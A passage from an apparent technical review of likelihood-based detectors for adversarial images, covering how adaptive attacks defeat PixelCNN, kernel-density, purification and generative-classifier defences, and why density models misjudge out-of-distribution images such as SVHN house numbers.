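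For δ = 8 this is 11.5 bits. A real PixelCNN would lose less, because its predictions become more spread out when the neighbouring pixels are noisy. For δ = 1, the increase is only 0.18 bits per dimension, or about 550 bits for the whole image, and clean images differ from one another by much more. If their bits per dimension follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.0 and 1.75% of images above 4.5, the standard deviation is about 0.7. Changing each value in an average image by one level would then lower its p-value from 0.5 to about 0.4. The defender can't compare the image with the original, so a drop of this size is easy to miss.

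The lower limit for noise does not apply to adversarial changes, because they are not random. For a given classifier, FGSM turns each labelled image into exactly one altered image, so the attacked images have almost no more entropy than the clean ones. Their likelihood falls because of the mismatch term. A PixelCNN trained on clean images cannot predict the pattern of small increases and decreases in pixel values from the neighbouring pixels, so encoding the pattern takes extra bits, as encoding noise would. An attack whose pattern matched the model's predictions would not add these bits.

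### Density in the classifier's features

Earlier in 2017, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, had tried a density test that used the classifier's internal features instead of pixels. They expected images of one class to form a simpler shape in the last hidden layer, just before the network computes its outputs. If the classifier labels an image x as class t, the detector compares its features with those of the training images X_t of that class:

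K(x) = (1 / |X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²), summed over all s in X_t

Here φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. K(x) is called a kernel density estimate, and the detector flags images for which it is low. Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, evidently by mistake, because without it the estimate would grow with distance and the detector would flag the most typical images.

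If an attack makes the classifier label a frog as a truck, the detector measures how close the frog's features are to those of real trucks. Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits from MNIST through the steps of a BIM attack. The density under the correct class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the predicted label changed. The researchers expected the attacked image to stop short of the region where real members of the wrong class lie.

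On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a lower density than the original in 70% of cases for FGSM and 92% for CW. It also had a lower density than a noisy image with an equally large change in 70% of cases for FGSM and 90% for CW. The feature-space test can therefore often distinguish an attack from harmless noise, which the PixelCNN test was not built to do. It performed worst on FGSM, which is among the easiest attacks to detect from pixels.

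Their full detector combined the density with uncertainty, measured by how much the network's outputs vary when random parts of it are switched off. They trained it on examples of the attacks and counted both clean and noisy images as harmless. The detector's AUC was 0.93 on MNIST and 0.86 on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner then re-tested the density estimate alone, first using an attack that didn't try to fool it. The estimate detected the attack on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where the attacked image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density 92% of the time for an attack with the same name.

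The two experiments used different attacks and classifiers. Feinman and colleagues used a version of CW that limits the number of changed pixels, with an average L2 distance of 2.70, while Carlini and Wagner used the version that minimises L2 distance and needs only a small fraction of that. Feinman and colleagues attacked a 12-layer network with 82.6% accuracy, and Carlini and Wagner attacked a ResNet with 91.5%. Neither paper isolates the cause of the different results. One possibility is that the attack moves the features towards the wrong class, since the network computes each class's output directly from them. Whatever the cause, the effect does not go in the same direction for all adversarial images.

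On MNIST the detector worked until Carlini and Wagner targeted it. They added a term for the density to their usual optimisation problem:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + max(−log K(x′) − m, 0))

The term ℓ(x′) rewards the wrong label, and m is the median of −log K over the training images. The new term is zero once the attacked image has a higher density than half of the training images, or a p-value of about 0.5 or more. The attackers first ran the ordinary attack and then continued from its result with the new formula.

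This fooled the detector, but the mean L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the change. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, these distances correspond to about 19 and 35 levels per pixel. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, did just as well. The detector made attacks on MNIST harder, and Carlini and Wagner suggest this is because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an input with stored examples. It offered no such protection on CIFAR-10, where changes of less than one level can be enough.

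Researchers still use tests of this kind. In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) summarise the features of each class by a mean and a covariance matrix, and measure how far a new input lies from the nearest class. They estimate the mean and covariance in a way that tolerates corrupted training examples. Their test attacks include FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW.

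### What attacks do and what they have to do

Experiments with unaware attackers can rule out a detector. If it misses attacks that were not designed to evade it, as the kernel density test did on CIFAR-10, it will not stop an attacker who knows about it. A success is harder to interpret, because the attacks were not designed to keep the likelihood high. FGSM changes every value by 8 levels because its formula uses only the sign of the gradient, while CW fools the same classifier with much smaller changes. Much of the drop in likelihood for FGSM images therefore comes from how FGSM builds them. The experiments establish that common attacks happen to produce unlikely images, but they do not establish that every attack must.

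Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detector based on principal components, which are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. On MNIST, adversarial digits differed strongly from clean ones along the last components, where clean digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the picture, where the pixels of clean digits are nearly always exactly zero and ordinary attacks leave slightly positive values. These changes put the attacked digits where clean digits almost never occur, but they were not needed to fool the classifier. When Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the first components, it still produced adversarial digits, and the detector missed them.

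## Experiments with attackers who target the detector

Uesato and colleagues ran both an unaware and an aware attack against a PixelCNN detector of the kind that Song and colleagues had proposed.

### One detector, two attackers

They first confirmed the earlier result. Their detector flagged every image above 4.68 bits per dimension, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images. When they attacked the classifier with PGD at ε = 8 without trying to evade the detector, it caught 99.7% of the attacked images.

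For the second attack they kept the density model, the budget and the cutoff. They changed only the quantity that PGD tries to minimise:

J(x) − λ · log p(x)

J(x) is the classifier's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class, so it is negative when the classifier gets the image wrong. The second term is the negative log-likelihood under the PixelCNN, and λ sets its weight. The detector flagged 0% of the images from this attack, less than the 1% of clean images it flags by mistake.

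The attacked images were also more likely than the clean images they came from, so moving the cutoff would not help. Any cutoff that flags an attacked image would also flag its original. If every attacked image is more likely than its original, the detection rate cannot exceed the false-positive rate at any cutoff, so the detector does no better than flagging images at random.

A two-sided test might catch images whose likelihood is unusually high, but an attacker who knows about the upper cutoff can stop raising the likelihood once it reaches an ordinary value. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the kernel density detector already worked this way, since its extra loss term dropped to zero once an image's estimated density reached the median for the training images.

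Uesato and colleagues define "obscurity" as the gap between a defence's error rate under the worst possible attack and its error rate under the attack used in a test. When obscurity is high, as it is for the PixelCNN detector tested with ordinary PGD, the attack misses many adversarial examples.

### Why one image can meet both goals

The budget is much larger than the attacker needs to fool the classifier. In Song and colleagues' experiments, BIM with ε = 2 cut the ResNet's accuracy from 92% to 10%. An attacker with ε = 8 could change each value by two levels to fool the classifier and still have six levels left for raising the likelihood.

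Clean images also contain noise that the attacker can remove. In the rough model from the previous section, the density model predicts each value with a standard deviation of two levels, and a clean value takes about 3.05 bits to encode. Moving every value to the model's prediction would reduce this to about 2.33 bits. An unpredictable pattern of plus or minus two levels would then add 0.18 × 2², or about 0.72 bits, which brings the total back to 3.05. The attacker would have replaced the image's own noise with an adversarial pattern of the same size without changing the likelihood, and nearly all values would still be within eight levels of the original.

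This calculation assumes that the predictions stay the same when the pixels change, but in a real PixelCNN they change too. It also leaves out the attacker's freedom to choose among a huge number of patterns that fool the classifier and favor those that the PixelCNN predicts well. That may be why the images from the real attack had a higher likelihood than the clean images instead of merely matching it.

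### Purification

Song and colleagues had considered aware attackers, but for a second use of the PixelCNN, called PixelDefend. PixelDefend tries to repair a suspicious image instead of rejecting it. It replaces each value in the image in turn with the value within 16 levels of the original that is most probable under the PixelCNN. The classifier then labels the repaired, or "purified", image.

The purifier worked well against attackers who ignored it. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, it raised the ResNet's accuracy on BIM images from 0% to 46% and on CW images from 0% to 78%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. A version of the method, combined with a classifier trained on FGSM images, reached 70% accuracy on the strongest attack.

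The effect of purification suggests what an attacker who knows about the detector could do. Purification made the p-value test much weaker, and purified DeepFool and CW images were barely distinguishable from clean ones. The ResNet still mislabelled 54% of the purified BIM images, and some of those it mislabelled were probably fairly likely under the generative model. However, they could differ from the originals by up to 24 levels per pixel, eight from the attacker and 16 from the purifier.

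### Three reasons to expect failure

Song and colleagues gave three reasons why adversarial examples that fool the purifier and the classifier at once should be hard to find. If any of these reasons also applied to the detector, it would make the detector seem safer.

One obstacle to attacking PixelDefend was vanishing gradients. PixelDefend runs the PixelCNN again for each value it replaces, so its output depends on the input through a chain of thousands of network evaluations, along which derivatives can shrink towards zero. When the researchers ran BIM through the whole chain, the attacked images were identical to the originals. Generating 100 of them took about ten hours on one graphics card, and none fooled the system.

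This obstacle doesn't exist for the detector, which computes the likelihood directly without repairing the image, so Uesato and colleagues could attack it with ordinary PGD. For the purifier they used SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the system's outputs for many small random changes to the input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used a different method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Because a purified image is close to the input, they computed the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. This gradient is only approximate, but it was accurate enough for the attack to work.

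The large amount of computation an attack needs is not a good defence either. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. Uesato and colleagues found that their own attack on PixelDefend also needed a lot of computation, and took this as a reason to suspect that an attacker with more computing power would find still more adversarial examples.

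Song and colleagues also tried to raise the likelihood of ten FGSM images with a standard gradient-based optimiser, starting from 100 random points for each image. Most attempts failed, and the optimiser often made the images less likely. They attributed this to the "rugged gradient landscape" of PixelCNN and concluded that gradient-based attacks would be especially difficult.

Uesato and colleagues found that the difficulty came from how the model represented pixel values. When they replaced the original PixelCNN's 256 separate probabilities with a smooth curve over the colour scale, gradient ascent did raise the likelihood. A plausible explanation is that separate probabilities have no slope between one value and the next, so the gradient includes only the effect of changing a pixel on the predictions for later pixels. With the smooth curve, it also includes the more direct effect on the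 pixel's own probability.

PixelDefend also shows that the likelihood surface is not a serious barrier to attackers. It raises the likelihood of attacked images without using gradients, and an attacker can run the same procedure.

The last reason was that the classifier and the density model are trained separately. Song and colleagues expected the changes that raise an image's likelihood to have little correlation with the changes that cause classification errors, which would make it harder to find a misclassified image with a high likelihood.

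A low correlation helps the attacker, who wants to fool the classifier while keeping the likelihood high. These goals would conflict if the changes that fool the classifier also lowered the likelihood. If the direction that fools the classifier is unrelated to the one that raises the likelihood, the attacker can move along one with little effect on the other. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√3,072, or 0.02. A small step halfway between two perpendicular directions has about 71% of the effect on each goal that a step of the same length aimed only at that goal would have.

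### Re-tests of the purifier

Uesato and colleagues rebuilt PixelDefend with the smooth pixel likelihood. Their version classified 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at ε = 8 under an FGSM attack on the unprotected classifier, but only 10% under an SPSA attack on the whole system, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing among ten classes. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% that PixelDefend had originally achieved with an ordinary ResNet at the same budget.

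Athalye and colleagues also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier, which is trained on attacked images, made it no more robust than adversarial training alone. This contradicts the large gains reported in the original PixelDefend paper, where the attacks did not take the purifier into account.

They studied a similar purifier, Defense-GAN, on MNIST. It replaces the input with the closest image that a generator network can produce. They found misclassified digits, very close to real ones, that the generator could produce exactly. A perfect purifier would therefore return these images unchanged. The actual purifier is imperfect and alters some of them, so they built a second attack for it, which succeeded 45% of the time.

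Some defences keep part of their accuracy under such attacks. Uesato and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD images, using the method of Mądry and colleagues, and its accuracy was 47% against PGD at ε = 8. SPSA was a slightly weaker attack, leaving accuracy at 51%, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Athalye and colleagues also found no attack that lowered the method's accuracy below what was originally claimed. Of the nine defences they studied, all accepted at the same machine learning conference in 2018, seven appeared strong because attackers could not use their gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

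### One model to classify and detect

The experiments so far pair a density model with a separate classifier, and the attacker exploits the differences between them. A defender could avoid this by using one generative model for both detection and classification.

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) built such a system, called deep Bayes. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given an image, whereas a generative classifier learns p(x, y), the joint probability of an image x and a label y, and chooses the label that makes this probability highest. Deep Bayes approximates these joint probabilities with a variational autoencoder.

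The same numbers can serve as detector outputs. The marginal rule adds up the joint probabilities over all labels, which gives p(x), and rejects the image if

−log p(x) > δ

This is the likelihood test again. The logit rule also takes the predicted label F(x) into account, and has a separate cutoff for each class:

−log p(x, F(x)) > δ_F(x)

The name comes from "logits", the usual term for a classifier's raw outputs, which in deep Bayes are the logarithms of the joint probabilities.

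An attacker who makes the model label a cat as a dog must also make the image likely as a picture of a dog to pass the logit rule. If the model is accurate, only images that resemble dogs meet this condition, and an image that resembles a dog is not an adversarial picture of a cat. The attacker can't treat changing the label and avoiding detection as separate goals, because the detector checks the same quantity that decides the label. This argument holds only if the model is accurate on the images an attacker can reach.

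Li and colleagues set the cutoffs so that the detector flagged 5% of clean training images. On MNIST, their generative classifiers mostly resisted attacks better than comparable ordinary classifiers. The detector caught attackers who didn't know about it when they used a budget of at least 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 (0.3 is about 77 of the 255 levels). Budgets on MNIST are this large because nearly all its pixels are black or white.

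Natural images were harder. The fully generative versions they tried on CIFAR-10 labelled fewer than half of the clean images correctly, so they switched to a task with only two of its classes, aeroplanes and frogs. On that task the models labelled about 90% of clean images correctly, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. GBZ, their most robust model, had an accuracy of 84% under PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to about 13 levels. When the limit was about 25 levels, which makes the changes visible to people, many attacks succeeded and neither the marginal nor the logit rule detected them, even though the attackers did not know about the detector.

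### An attack on both parts of deep Bayes

In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the whole system. The attack combined the classifier's error with a penalty for exceeding the detector's cutoff. The table gives their results for GBZ with the logit rule on MNIST, at a budget of about 51 levels. The last column, which follows from the two before it, gives the share of all images on which the attack both fools the classifier and escapes detection.

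| Weight on escaping detection | Accuracy | Detection rate for successful attacks | Fools both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% |

A higher weight lowered the detection rate but also made the attack less successful against the classifier. Li and colleagues concluded that this attacker could not fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time.

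The last column supports a weaker conclusion, because targeting the detector raised the share of images that fooled both the classifier and the detector from 6% to 22%. A second model, GBY, shows the same rise. The attacker can also try every weight on an image and keep any result that works, so the combined success rate could be higher than 22%. On MNIST, the trade-off between fooling the classifier and evading the detector protects most of the images, but attackers clearly gain from knowing about the detector.

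On aeroplanes and frogs the trade-off gave much less protection. With a budget of about 25 levels, the aware attack reduced accuracy to about 60% for GBZ and 30% for GBY. The logit rule detected only about 6% of attacks on GBZ and 1% on GBY. More than a third of the images therefore got past both the classifier and the detector in GBZ, and more than two thirds did in GBY. Changing the weight on the detector made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suspect that the attack kept finding the same "hole", a region where the model assigns a high density to images unlike any in the data. Using a single model for both tasks rules out such holes only if the model is accurate. Theirs measured errors pixel by pixel, which they consider poorly suited to natural images.

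### The strongest result on MNIST

The best evidence for generative classifiers comes from Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), uses ten variational autoencoders, one trained on each digit. To label an image, ABS searches each autoencoder for the code that best explains the image, starting from the best of 8,000 random codes, and picks the digit whose autoencoder gives the image the highest likelihood. A binary version first rounds every pixel to black or white.

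They attacked each model with many methods and counted an image as correct only if all of them failed. The attacks included one that exploits the structure of ABS. The table shows the accuracy that remained, in per cent, for three kinds of budget:

| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| L2 distance up to 1.5 | 8 | 35 | 80 | 39 |
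| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | 0 | 88 | 8 | 77 |
| Up to 12 pixels, by any amount | 19 | 0 | 78 | 82 |

The adversarially trained network is from Mądry and colleagues, who trained it for the budget in the third row. ABS was far more robust than this network in the second and fourth rows. When an attack on ABS succeeded with a small L2 distance, people often saw the altered digit as something between the old class and the new one, so it hardly counts as an adversarial example.

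ABS did poorly when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3. The binary version did well, but much of its robustness came from rounding the inputs, since an ordinary network with rounded inputs still had an accuracy of 64%. No version did well in all three rows.

ABS also comes with a partial guarantee. The likelihood of each class depends on the distance between the image and the best reconstruction from that class, and a small change to the image changes this distance only slightly. Schott and colleagues used this to calculate, for each digit, an L2 distance within which no attack can change the label. The guaranteed distance averages 0.69, less than a third of the median distance of 2.3 at which their attacks succeeded. The calculation assumes that the search finds the best reconstruction, which they could check only by experiment.

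The method has not worked well on natural photographs. In a preliminary trial on CIFAR-10, ABS labelled only 54% of clean images correctly.

### From digits to photographs

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, tested a single model on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The model was a normalising flow that gives each class its own bell curve in the space of transformed images. It correctly labelled about 99% of clean MNIST digits and 84% of clean CIFAR-10 images, making it a much better CIFAR-10 classifier than the earlier generative ones. The detector flagged images with a low likelihood.

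The experiments used two attacks, CW and the boundary attack, each in a version unaware of the detector and a version aware of it. The aware version of CW adds a penalty for exceeding the detector's cutoff. The aware version of the boundary attack treats "flagged by the detector" as an additional class to avoid. It also starts from a real image of the wrong class instead of the usual random pixels, which the detector would flag immediately.

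The table shows how often each attack succeeded within a fixed L2 distance, for one of two similar versions of the flow:

| Dataset and attack | Unaware: fools classifier | Unaware: fools both | Aware: fools classifier | Aware: fools both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CW | 100% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| MNIST, boundary | 82% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 97% | 0% | 99% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, boundary | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% |

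On CIFAR-10, the modified boundary attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection every time, even though the detector was unusually strict. The detector rejected any image above 4 bits per dimension, which included 21.4% of clean test images. The attack's distance limit was 33/255, or about 0.6 intensity levels per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values.

The same attack had a 0% success rate on MNIST, as the table shows. Its path from one digit to another runs through blends of the two, which are improbable under the flow, whereas blends of two CIFAR-10 photographs are about as likely as real photographs. The MNIST detector is still vulnerable to the unaware boundary attack, which can cross the improbable region because it ignores the detector on the way. That attack fooled both the classifier and the detector for 43% of the digits. An attacker who knows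 about the detector can still use this attack, so the risk on MNIST is better estimated as at least 43%.

The results depended heavily on the choice of attack. The aware version of CW fooled both parts on only 6% of CIFAR-10 images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the detector look nearly perfect. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues found similar robustness to CW but never tried the boundary attack.

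### How little the label weighs

The logit rule is meant to detect images that do not fit their labels. It has little effect on natural images because the label accounts for a tiny part of the likelihood. Knowing which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to saves at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on average, out of the more than 10,000 bits needed to describe a whole CIFAR-10 image.

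Fetaya and colleagues show that a generative classifier can be confident on the basis of a very small difference in likelihood. For the correct label to get a probability of at least 99.999%, it is enough that its joint log-likelihood exceeds that of every other label by

log₂ 10 + log₂(0.99999 / 0.00001) ≈ 20 bits

The log-likelihoods of clean images differ by thousands of bits, so giving an image the wrong label barely changes where it ranks. The flow did not treat clean CIFAR-10 images paired with their most likely wrong label as outliers. The logit rule therefore behaves almost the same as the marginal rule, and an attacker needs to shift the difference in log-likelihood between two labels by only a few dozen bits to turn one confident answer into another.

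Training contributes to the problem. A flow trained for likelihood alone labelled 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Giving classification extra weight raised this to between 83% and 84% but made the likelihoods slightly worse. A conditional PixelCNN's accuracy rose from 25% to 86%, while its likelihoods worsened from 3.05 to 3.34 bits per dimension. Developers therefore have to trade accurate densities against accurate labels, although the argument for using a single model depends on both.

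Better training might reduce these errors, but a model that fits the data well on average can still miss adversarial examples. Fetaya and colleagues constructed an artificial distribution in which even a nearly perfect generative classifier has undetectable adversarial examples.

### Later re-tests and current detectors

By 2020, developers were testing most new defences against attackers who knew about the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and circumvented all thirteen, although nearly all had passed such a test by their own developers. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

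Deep Bayes was among the thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy on MNIST to below 50% by trying a few thousand random changes to each digit, within a budget of 0.3. This worked mainly because Deep Bayes estimates its likelihoods from random samples, ten by default, and the estimates vary so much that it misclassified an unaltered test image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the system made a mistake. Using more samples would fix this weakness but slow classification. Tramèr and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples that did not depend on the variation in the estimates.

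They also re-tested a statistical detector that adds random noise to the input and flags the image if the classifier's outputs change more than they usually do for clean images. Its developers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Like the PixelCNN detector, it relied on a side effect of common attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, while CW stops right at the border between two classes, where a little noise can flip the label. They instead altered the attacked image so that the classifier's outputs resembled those for a clean image from another class. The detection rate fell to 17%, or 10% for a more elaborate version of the detector. When they also made this resemblance robust to noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false-positive rate.

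Results for more recent detectors are hard to compare with these. Wan and Yang's VoteAlign, for example, detected 99.97% of adversarial images, but the attacks weren't designed to evade it. That figure is comparable to the PixelCNN detector's 99.7% against ordinary PGD, not to its 0% against the attack that targeted it. VoteAlign uses different features, so the PixelCNN's failure doesn't show that VoteAlign would fail too. Tramèr and colleagues stress that an attack has to be tailored to each defence, and that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen they

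 studied. A new detector, including one that uses a diffusion model's score instead of the likelihood, therefore has to be tested against an attack designed for it before its detection rate is evidence about attackers who know about the detector.

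## Ordinary images that receive the wrong likelihood

A likelihood test can fail even when nobody is attacking it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a density model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, gives pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images. The model should give house numbers a very low likelihood, because they have almost nothing in common with its training images, whereas an adversarial image differs from the original by only a few levels per pixel.

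### House numbers under a model of CIFAR-10

The house numbers come from SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from street photographs. They have the same size and colour format as CIFAR-10 images, so the same model can compute likelihoods for both. Nalisnick and colleagues trained the normalising flow Glow on CIFAR-10 and then compared the two test sets. They repeated the experiment in greyscale, with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes and shoes) and tested on MNIST digits. The table gives the average bits per dimension, where lower means more likely:

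| Training data | Its own training images | Its own test images | The other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

The likelihood gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits for a whole image. The entire distribution of SVHN's house numbers is shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few extreme images do not explain the gap. A detector that flags only unlikely images would let nearly all of the house numbers through.

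A PixelCNN, a variational autoencoder and an older flow called RealNVP all gave the same result as Glow. The problem also appeared with other training sets. A Glow trained on photographs of faces gave SVHN a higher likelihood than the faces. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 a slightly higher one. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models changed almost nothing. SVHN had the higher likelihood at every point in training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

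The effect occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN's own images of house numbers, as expected.

### The same centre and a smaller spread

Nalisnick and colleagues explained this asymmetry with an approximation. Let P be the distribution of the training images and Q that of the other dataset, and suppose that both have the same average image x₀. Expanding the log-density around x₀ up to second order gives

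average log p over Q − average log p over P ≈ ½ · Tr[∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

Here ∇² log p(x₀) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the log-density curves at x₀. Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr sums a matrix's diagonal entries. If the log-density decreases in every direction from x₀, as it does from the peak of a bell curve, images from the dataset that varies less lie closer to the peak and get a higher likelihood.

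The formula becomes much simpler for a flow whose determinant term is the same for every image. In the ordinary Glow, this term was what put SVHN ahead, so the researchers trained a constant-volume version to see whether the effect would disappear. It did not. For this version, the predicted difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is

(1 / 2σ²) · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

σ² is the variance of the flow's bell curve, and the three α's depend on the trained weights, one for each colour channel. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which the pixel variances of CIFAR-10 exceed those of SVHN, added up over the image. They correspond to a standard deviation of about 62 to 66 levels per pixel for CIFAR-10 and 56 to 59 for SVHN. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits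 inside of" CIFAR-10.

The account also predicts that reducing an image's contrast should make it more likely. Moving all pixel values closer to 128, the middle of the scale, did raise the likelihoods of both datasets. The approximation is still crude, because the average images of the two datasets differ by up to 38 levels in places and real log-densities are not quadratic.

### Blends of two photographs

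House numbers at least look like photographs. Fetaya and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 flow the boundary attack fooled every time, also tested images that belong to no real category. They took two correctly classified images from different classes and mixed them:

x_α = α · x₁ + (1 − α) · x₀

At α = 0.5, a blend of two images looks like a double exposure. They tried 100 values of α for each of 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, and every blend passed the detector's threshold, which rejects more than a fifth of real CIFAR-10 test images. On average, the blends were slightly more likely than the photographs they came from. With MNIST, the test worked as intended. The likelihood dropped between the two digits, and all the blends passed for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs.

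Blending two photographs weakens their fine detail, which probably explains much of the result. Averaging two unrelated patterns of equal strength produces one only about 71% as strong, so its pixels are easier to predict. Digits on black backgrounds have little fine detail to lose, and blending two of them produces grey strokes where a real digit would be black or white.

Fetaya and colleagues built a third dataset to find out why MNIST and CIFAR-10 behave so differently. They replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, blurred by varying amounts. The digits remained as easy to classify, with 98% accuracy even on unblurred backgrounds. But describing an image now took 4.58 bits per dimension, compared with 1.10 for plain MNIST, and blends of two images got likelihoods as high as they did on CIFAR-10.

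The experiment changed only the part of the image that is unrelated to its class. In plain MNIST, knowing the digit is enough to predict most of the pixels, but in a photograph of a cat, most of the bits encode the pose, fur and background.

### Image complexity

If likelihood mostly measures how predictable the pixels are, simple images should get high likelihoods wherever they come from. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested this with images of pure static in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They averaged the static over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, with the largest block producing a single flat colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step.

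They then compared likelihoods with file sizes. Across a dozen datasets, an image's size after lossless compression had a correlation below −0.9 with its log-likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10. This held for all three compressors they tried, including PNG. They point out that file size alone would detect foreign images about as accurately as the likelihood does.

Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension:

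S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S means the density model needs many bits compared with a general-purpose compressor. Suppose a compressor needs 5 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 3 for a house number. With the averages from Glow, S is about −1.5 for the photograph and −0.6 for the house number, so the house number is now more suspicious. Serrà and colleagues interpret S as a likelihood ratio between the compressor and the density model.

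The table shows the AUC for telling other images apart from CIFAR-10 training images. PixelCNN++ is a later version of PixelCNN.

| Images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flat colour | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
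| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| Random static | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works very well for simple images. It helps much less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but show other objects. The last row shows that some of the apparent success with Glow comes from overfitting. CIFAR-10 test images should have an AUC of 0.5, but theirs differs because the comparison used training images, which the model had fitted.

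*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods that diffusion models assign, and proposes a similar correction. "Out-of-distribution" inputs come from a different source than the training data.

### Background statistics

A compressor knows nothing about the training data. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the density model with a second model of the same kind instead. They train this background model on randomly altered copies of the training data, in which the alterations destroy much of the meaningful structure but leave general properties such as the amount of black background. The test statistic is

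log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model. If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels and the difference reflects the structure that only the first model has learned.

Part of their evidence comes from DNA sequences, where a simple background property is the share of letters that are G or C. The ratio depended less on this share than the plain likelihood did, and it raised the AUC for detecting unfamiliar sequences to 0.755.

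How well the ratio works depends heavily on the choice of alteration. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) trained variational autoencoders on CIFAR-10 and used the ratio to detect photographs of faces at different brightness levels. With random noise as the alteration, the AUC was 0.010 for very dark faces and 0.870 for very bright ones. With blur, it was 0.941 for the dark faces and 0.004 for the bright ones. A defender who doesn't know what kind of unusual image to expect can't tell which alteration to use. Choi and colleagues note that the complexity correction works poorly on variational autoencoders. Their own statistic estimates how much the model's parameters would change if the new image joined the training data, and its AUC stayed between 0.77 and 0.98 at all the brightness levels.

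### The typical set

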